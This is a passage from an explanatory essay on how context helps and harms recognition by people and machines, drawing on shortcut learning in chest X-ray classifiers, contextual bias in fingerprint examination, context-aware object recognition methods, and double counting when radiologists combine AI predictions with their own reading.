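| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either alone. In the combined test, many comparisons were between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and recognising the hospital is enough to get those right. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at them, gave an AUC of 0.861. Within one hospital, recognising the hospital doesn't help, because it is the same for every patient.

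A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two used different manufacturers' equipment, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's pictures with light and dark reversed.

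To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues made training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

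The better an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at those hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This is unusually good evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. But the Indiana results are imprecise, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

A hospital's pneumonia rate can be a legitimate prior, since a doctor should expect more pneumonia where it is more common. But the difference between these hospitals came partly from labelling, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted any report that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays also came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The network's prior therefore reflected report writers' habits and the selection of patients, as well as how common the disease was.

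Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. This shortcut could work at every hospital and still be useless, because it finds patients whom doctors have already treated.

Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a classifier for COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set included patients from up to almost a year later, so the patients, the virus and its treatment may all have changed.

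### The patient's history

Zech and colleagues point out that doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as the X-ray, and that their network had no information about symptoms. A patient's history, unlike the hospital's identity, can help to show who is ill within a single hospital, because it differs from patient to patient.

Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in X-rays of people with pneumonia as in other X-rays. If a patient has a fever and a cough, and the odds of pneumonia before the X-ray are 1 to 2, the shadow raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. For a patient with no symptoms and prior odds of 1 to 50, the same shadow gives a probability of only 7%. A network given only the X-ray has to give both patients the same answer.

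Some distinctions may be hard to make from an X-ray alone. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023) describes networks that sorted children's X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. They did well on a public collection but worse on a hospital's own X-rays, where the diagnoses also rested on tests for the pathogen. For one network, the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.19 lower. The drop was largest for viral pneumonia. The researchers' own system combines X-rays with blood test results. Because the two sets of X-rays differed in both hospital and method of diagnosis, the drop does not show how much of the difficulty lay in the images.

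A patient's history can also mislead doctors. If the radiologist considers a fever when interpreting an image, and the treating doctor then adds the fever to the radiologist's conclusion, they count the fever twice.

### Fingerprint examiners and the rest of the case

Fingerprint examiners decide whether a mark from a crime scene and a suspect's print came from the same finger. Marks are often distorted, so examiners may have to judge from poor evidence. In an early experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues asked examiners to judge pairs of prints they had judged before, this time with new information about the case. Some heard that the suspect had confessed, and others that the suspect had a verified alibi. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. Researchers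 have since found similar effects in other fields, including among DNA analysts who knew that a suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

The experiment was small, and the 17% probably includes judgements that would have changed on a second look without any story. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* (2025) notes that examiners disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. Only the excess over the rate of change without a story is due to context.

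Examiners are highly accurate in tests, as critics can also point out, but context could still strongly affect their judgment of the few difficult marks, which is where Bayes' rule predicts such an effect. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a test in which 226 examiners compared palm marks. They wrongly matched marks from different people 0.7% of the time and wrongly excluded true matches 9.5% of the time. Examiners appear to set a high threshold for declaring a match, as they should if a false match does more harm than a missed one.

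Fingerprint examiners can properly use some context, such as the surrounding ridges when they judge what a smudged ridge looked like. *Beyond minutiae* (2025) is about how people infer missing details of a print from its overall structure. A confession is a different kind of context because it is evidence about who left the mark but not about the ridges.

A confession makes a match more probable, so a lone investigator would be right to consider it. A fingerprint examiner's position is different because a court will hear about the confession separately. If the confession has influenced the examiner, the jury will treat the fingerprint as independent support for the confession, even though the examiner's finding was partly based on it.

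Some laboratories therefore withhold case information from fingerprint examiners. A manager reads the file and passes on only what the comparison requires, and the examiner records the features of the crime-scene mark before seeing the suspect's print. A second examiner may then repeat the comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion. Withholding information does little harm here because other people working on the case can still use it. In contrast, a radiologist who does not know a patient's history may miss something that nobody else will look for.

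Stephan Cowans was wrongly imprisoned because of a mistaken identification, and *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* (2026) recounts his remark that, as a juror, he would have voted to convict himself. *European exonerations* (2026) cites a count of more than 730 American exonerations that involved false or misleading forensic evidence. It names contextual bias as one cause, along with invalid methods such as bite-mark comparison. These records cannot show how many of the errors would have happened if the examiners had known nothing about the case. In some of the cases, the fingerprint evidence favoured the innocent defendant, and the jury convicted anyway.

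## Arguments for and against building context into recognition systems

Fingerprint laboratories withhold a suspect's confession from the examiner, while hospitals give radiologists the patient's history. Both practices are sensible, so a single rule for or against using context is unlikely to suit every recognition program. People who say a program should "model context" may also mean different things.

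### Three proposals

The simplest proposal is to give a program context, such as the whole photograph, a caption or a patient's history, and let training determine how that context affects the answer. Vision-language models already work this way.

Another proposal is to represent context separately from the object. One part of the program estimates what the object is from its own image, another estimates what the surroundings make likely, and a known rule combines the two. iNaturalist does this with its image classifier and its map of where species live. This lets people check, replace or leave out the context estimate.

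Engineers can also design the program to adjust how much it relies on context in each case. Bayes' rule already does part of this, because a prior has little effect when the image is clear. But the rule assumes the prior is correct. If a program is moved to a new hospital, its prior may be wrong, and it should then rely on the prior less than the rule prescribes.

An engineer can accept one of these proposals and reject the others. CATNet, for example, uses context without keeping it separate, and iNaturalist keeps it separate without checking when it is unreliable.

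In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to other researchers' habit of dismissing every link between objects and backgrounds as "spurious". In their method, RCOR, a detector finds regions that probably contain an object and scores how object-like each one is. A classifier labels each cropped region and, separately, the whole photograph. RCOR multiplies the classifier's confidence in each label by the object score and keeps the label with the highest result. In one photograph, CLIP labelled a car "plug" from the crop, with 46% confidence, and "car" from the whole picture, with 80%. In another, it labelled an apple "tennis ball" from the whole picture, with 89%, and "apple" from the crop, with 99%. RCOR chose the right label both times.

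### When the image does not settle the answer

The main argument for using context has three premises. Some images fit several objects about equally well. Something outside the object makes some of those objects more probable than others. And the program's estimates of these probabilities are good enough to use. If all three are true, a program that uses context will be right more often than one that ignores it.

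The premise about images is clearly true of blurred photographs and sparse drawings, but less often of ordinary photographs. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and put them on black, white or noisy backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Janouskova and colleagues found a much smaller difference with a small convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which was 82.2% correct when given a crop around the object and 82.4% correct when given the whole photograph. Crops enlarge the object and keep a little of the background, which may explain why accuracy fell so little.

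Opponents can argue that a system with a poor image should get a better one instead of relying on context. A camera can zoom in, or a program can wait for the next video frame. This is usually the better remedy when it is available, because a sharper image also helps with a mailbox in a kitchen, where context suggests the wrong object. However, zooming in on a drawing cannot recover lines that the artist left out.

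### Narrowing the search

When Bar and Ullman proposed that context could narrow a program's search, recognition programs typically compared every object in the image with every stored model, so trying the most likely models first could save a lot of computation. Oliva and Torralba thought context would help even with objects that a program could identify from their own features, because it leaves fewer categories, sizes and positions to consider.

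The saving in computation matters less now, because a modern classifier calculates scores for all its labels in one pass. Ruling out 900 of 1,000 labels saves almost nothing, though it may still prevent some mistakes. The saving still matters when finding an object in a very large image, because examining every part at full resolution takes a lot of computation. People avoid searching that way. When eight people searched a street scene for pedestrians, they looked first where pedestrians normally are and ignored a flag, the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

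Search guided by context can miss an object in an unexpected place, so how much it should rely on context depends on the task. Oliva and Torralba point out that a parking meter on the roof of a house is certainly not the one somebody is looking for. This holds for a driver who wants to pay for parking, but a police officer looking for a stolen meter would want to find it.

### Drawings are made for viewers

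Unlike a camera, a person drawing a picture can leave out details that they expect viewers to work out from the rest of it. The cartoonist who drew Bar and Ullman's glass of beer needed only a few lines because readers would see the complete figure. If the right interpretation of a drawing is the one the artist intended, a program that ignores the surroundings misses information that the artist relied on.

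One objection is that not everyone who draws thinks about the viewer. A young child may leave out a dog's legs because legs are hard to draw. Context can still help identify such a drawing, but only for the simpler reason that the lines are ambiguous.

The argument also justifies only the context that the artist and viewer share, such as the other parts of the drawing, a caption or a conversation, and not a prior learned from photographs. If a child draws a fish in a tree, a program that answers "bird" because trees usually contain birds has misread the drawing.

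### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against designing human knowledge into AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use much more computation eventually did better. In vision, neural networks that learned from examples replaced programs that searched for edges and for solid shapes much like those in Biederman's theory. Sutton added that building in knowledge takes time away from work on general methods.

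This argument applies to context only if large models learn to use context without special design, and they do. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models (convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models) on objects pasted onto 1,137 backgrounds. They rated an object as a better fit for a background when ten classifiers had more similar representations of the object's label and the label of the photograph the background came from. All 35 models became less accurate as the fit worsened, so all had learned to use backgrounds.

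The same result can also be used to answer Sutton, because it suggests that the models give context too much weight. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched backgrounds, although the objects were equally visible. Pasting may have left some artificial edges, but the decline remained when the researchers accounted for them.

Bersch and colleagues also examined one vision transformer's mistakes. In some, many of the image patches supported the right label, but the network's final answer was wrong. The right label was among its top five in 98.7% of these cases. The researchers then tried a rule that could replace the top label with the runner-up if the patches supporting the runner-up were more tightly clustered. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. They chose the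 rule's settings using the same pictures, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. Still, the result shows that the network had often extracted the evidence it needed even when its final answer was wrong.

Sutton could answer that larger models will learn to do this as well. RCOR's results partly support that answer. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, RCOR improved the small ConvNeXt by 15 points but the stronger vision-language model SigLIP2 by only 5. It did not improve very large supervised models. Janouskova and colleagues attribute this to errors in locating the object.

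In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people should count everything a solution requires, and that every successful one so far has required a great deal of human ingenuity. For example, Sutton lists convolution among the few notions that modern networks use, but someone had to decide that a network should apply the same filter everywhere in an image.

Sutton's argument also has little bearing on context outside the picture. A network cannot tell from an X-ray whether the patient has a cough, however many X-rays it trains on. An engineer has to supply that information, and can do so without writing any rules about how to use it. The bitter lesson is therefore a good argument against programming in facts about hats and faces, but a weaker one against keeping the prior separate, because engineers often do this so that people can inspect or change the prior,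 even if accuracy stays the same.

### Errors on rare cases

Borji calls context a "two-edge sword". A model that learns that keyboards appear next to monitors may fail to recognize a keyboard by itself. More generally, context helps with ordinary cases but hurts with unusual ones, which may matter most.

Suppose a program classifies 1,000 objects in their usual settings and 10 in unusual ones. Using context raises its accuracy on the first group from 90% to 95% and lowers its accuracy on the second from 80% to 40%. This corrects 50 errors and introduces four, so overall accuracy improves. But overall accuracy counts all errors equally. If an error on an object in an unusual setting does more than 12.5 times as much harm as an error on one in its usual setting, using context increases the total harm.

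One reply is that the program can use context to estimate probabilities and still take the harm into account when deciding what to do. This works if the probabilities are accurate, but a program has few examples of rare cases to learn from.

Another reply is to weigh context case by case, as RCOR does. The table shows its accuracy on three collections. In Hard ImageNet, objects strongly tend to appear with particular backgrounds.

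| Model and photographs | Whole photograph | Crop around object | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| SigLIP2, Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |

RCOR kept most of the benefit of whichever input was better, the crop or the whole photograph, and sometimes did better than both. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain would come from combining any two predictions. With ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, RCOR did worse than the crop alone because the wrong answer from the whole photograph sometimes had the higher score. Confidence is an imperfect way to detect a misleading background because the background can itself make a model confident.

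### When somebody else will combine the evidence

Another objection applies when people combine a program's output with other evidence. If they already know the context and cannot tell how much it affected the output, they will probably count the context twice. On this view, the output should be based only on the image of the object itself.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) supports the concern about double counting with a theoretical model of a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. The benefit to the person is the value of the AI's new information minus the harm from counting shared information twice. When there is little overlap, the AI always helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With high overlap, it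 is always better to leave the decision to the person alone or the AI alone.

According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), people who give an AI too little weight may partly cancel the effect of double counting, which can hide the problem. In ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with an AI's help, the help raised accuracy by 21 points even though people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

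Reporting image evidence alone has two drawbacks. The context is lost if nobody later in the process knows it, and the person's evidence still overlaps with the program's if both look at the same image. An engineer can avoid the first problem by having the program report two numbers, one for the image alone and one that includes the context, but the program must then represent context separately. The overlap needs a different solution, because it would remain even if the program never used context.

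### Whether machine vision should resemble human vision

People use context to recognize images, but that does not mean machines should. A scientist modeling human vision wants the model to succeed and fail where people do, while an engineer usually wants a tool that gives correct answers.

These goals used to seem compatible, because networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain activity better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this held only up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Beyond that, more accurate networks were worse at predicting how cells respond in the part of a monkey's brain that processes objects. A 2023 network that outperformed people at labelling photographs predicted these responses no better than a small network from 2019.

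Linsley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of photographs that mattered for recognition. The most accurate networks agreed with people less than some less accurate ones did, and often relied on backgrounds and watermarks. The researchers conclude that vision science needs its own models, trained in ways that reflect biology. They accept that the networks' unfamiliar strategies may be valuable for other work, such as analysing medical images. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which larger models, longer training and other common ways of improving accuracy reduced agreement with human perception.

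Other researchers think vision systems work better when they resemble human vision. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels (2024)* describes training a model to imitate people's judgements of similarity and using it to adjust large vision networks. The adjusted networks matched people better and did better on other tasks, including with pictures unlike those in their training. Google DeepMind (2025) presented this approach as a step towards more trustworthy systems. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision (2025)*, researchers trained networks on pictures whose sharpness, colour and contrast changed as they do in human vision between birth and age 25. This brought the networks closer to people's ability to cope with poor images.

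These results show that copying some features of human vision can make a tool more robust, but the experiments did not isolate people's use of context, so they are not evidence for copying it. Context also causes people to make errors, as it did with Palmer's mailbox, and a tool that used context the same way would repeat those errors. Human performance shows that using context well is possible, but engineers still have to test whether it helps their tool.

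Some tools, however, need to judge images as people do. Born and colleagues note that developers increasingly use models in place of human raters. A program that predicts which pictures people will find similar should change its predictions when context changes people's judgments.

### A child's drawing

Suppose a child draws an oval with four lines under it, next to a house, and a program has to identify the oval. It could be a dog or a table. The case for using context is strong here because the lines do not settle the answer, nobody can take a better picture, and the child probably expects the viewer to look at the whole page. Matching a person's interpretation is also a reasonable goal, since the child drew for people.

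Bar and Ullman's results suggest interpreting a child's drawing by starting with its clearest parts and using them to identify the rest. The child's own description should count for more than what usually appears next to houses, because children draw unusual scenes on purpose. If the child said "that's Grandma's horse" about an oval, the oval is a horse, even if it is bigger than the house.

A program that interprets children's drawings has little need to keep the prior separate, since nobody is likely to merge its answer with other evidence. An error does little harm, and the program can correct it by asking the child. It should offer more than one interpretation when the drawing is unclear, and perhaps ask the child to talk about the picture instead of saying what it shows.

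### Obstacles on the road

A vehicle's vision system also receives poor images, such as the blobs in Oliva and Torralba's street scene. But its errors can kill people, and some of the most dangerous obstacles, like a sofa on a motorway, are rare. On the ORIC test, GPT-5 missed unexpected objects more often than it reported objects that weren't there, and this pattern of errors would be dangerous in a vehicle.

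Detecting that something solid is in the way can be separated from identifying it. A vehicle may have to brake before it can identify the object, and a sensor that measures distance can help to detect a sofa without any expectation about sofas. Identifying the object matters more for predicting what will happen next, since a pedestrian may step sideways and a parked car will not. Context helps with that prediction, for example because a child is more likely to run into the road after a ball has rolled into it.

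A vehicle that ignored context might brake for every shadow. Suppose one in every 10,000 similar stretches of road has an obstacle, and failing to brake for one does 100 times as much harm as braking for nothing. If the image is 1,000 times more likely with an obstacle than without one, the probability of an obstacle is only about 9%, but the vehicle should brake because the expected harm of continuing is about ten times greater than that of braking. If the image is only 10 times more likely with an obstacle, the probability is about 0.1%, and braking would do more harm than good. The vehicle can keep watching, since the image will improve as the vehicle gets closer.

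The vehicle should therefore use the prior, but the prior must never be low enough to overrule clear evidence of an obstacle. Keeping the prior separate would let engineers test this and raise it where debris is likely, for example after an accident. RCOR's method of choosing the more confident answer would be a poor safeguard, since whatever made a network miss the sofa may also make it confident that the road is empty.

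### A second opinion on an X-ray

Radiologists who get a program's second opinion on an X-ray will combine it with other evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well they do this. The study gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays alone, with a program's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The program had trained on about 250,000 X-rays and did not receive the history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

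Agarwal and colleagues found that patients' clinical histories improved radiologists' diagnoses from X-rays. A computer program's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions helped when the program was very confident and made diagnoses worse when it was uncertain. The study also found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Because both came partly from the same X-ray, the radiologists could count the same shadow twice.

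These results support keeping the patient's history out of the program's main output, so that the radiologist does not count a fever twice. But the program in the experiment already left the history out, and its predictions still did not help on average. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the program alone. Alternatively, the radiologist and the program could judge the X-ray separately, and a formula could combine their judgements using measurements of how much they usually overlap. The hospital would need to measure the overlap on its own patients, because a program that has learned to recognise the hospital may agree with its radiologists for the wrong reasons.
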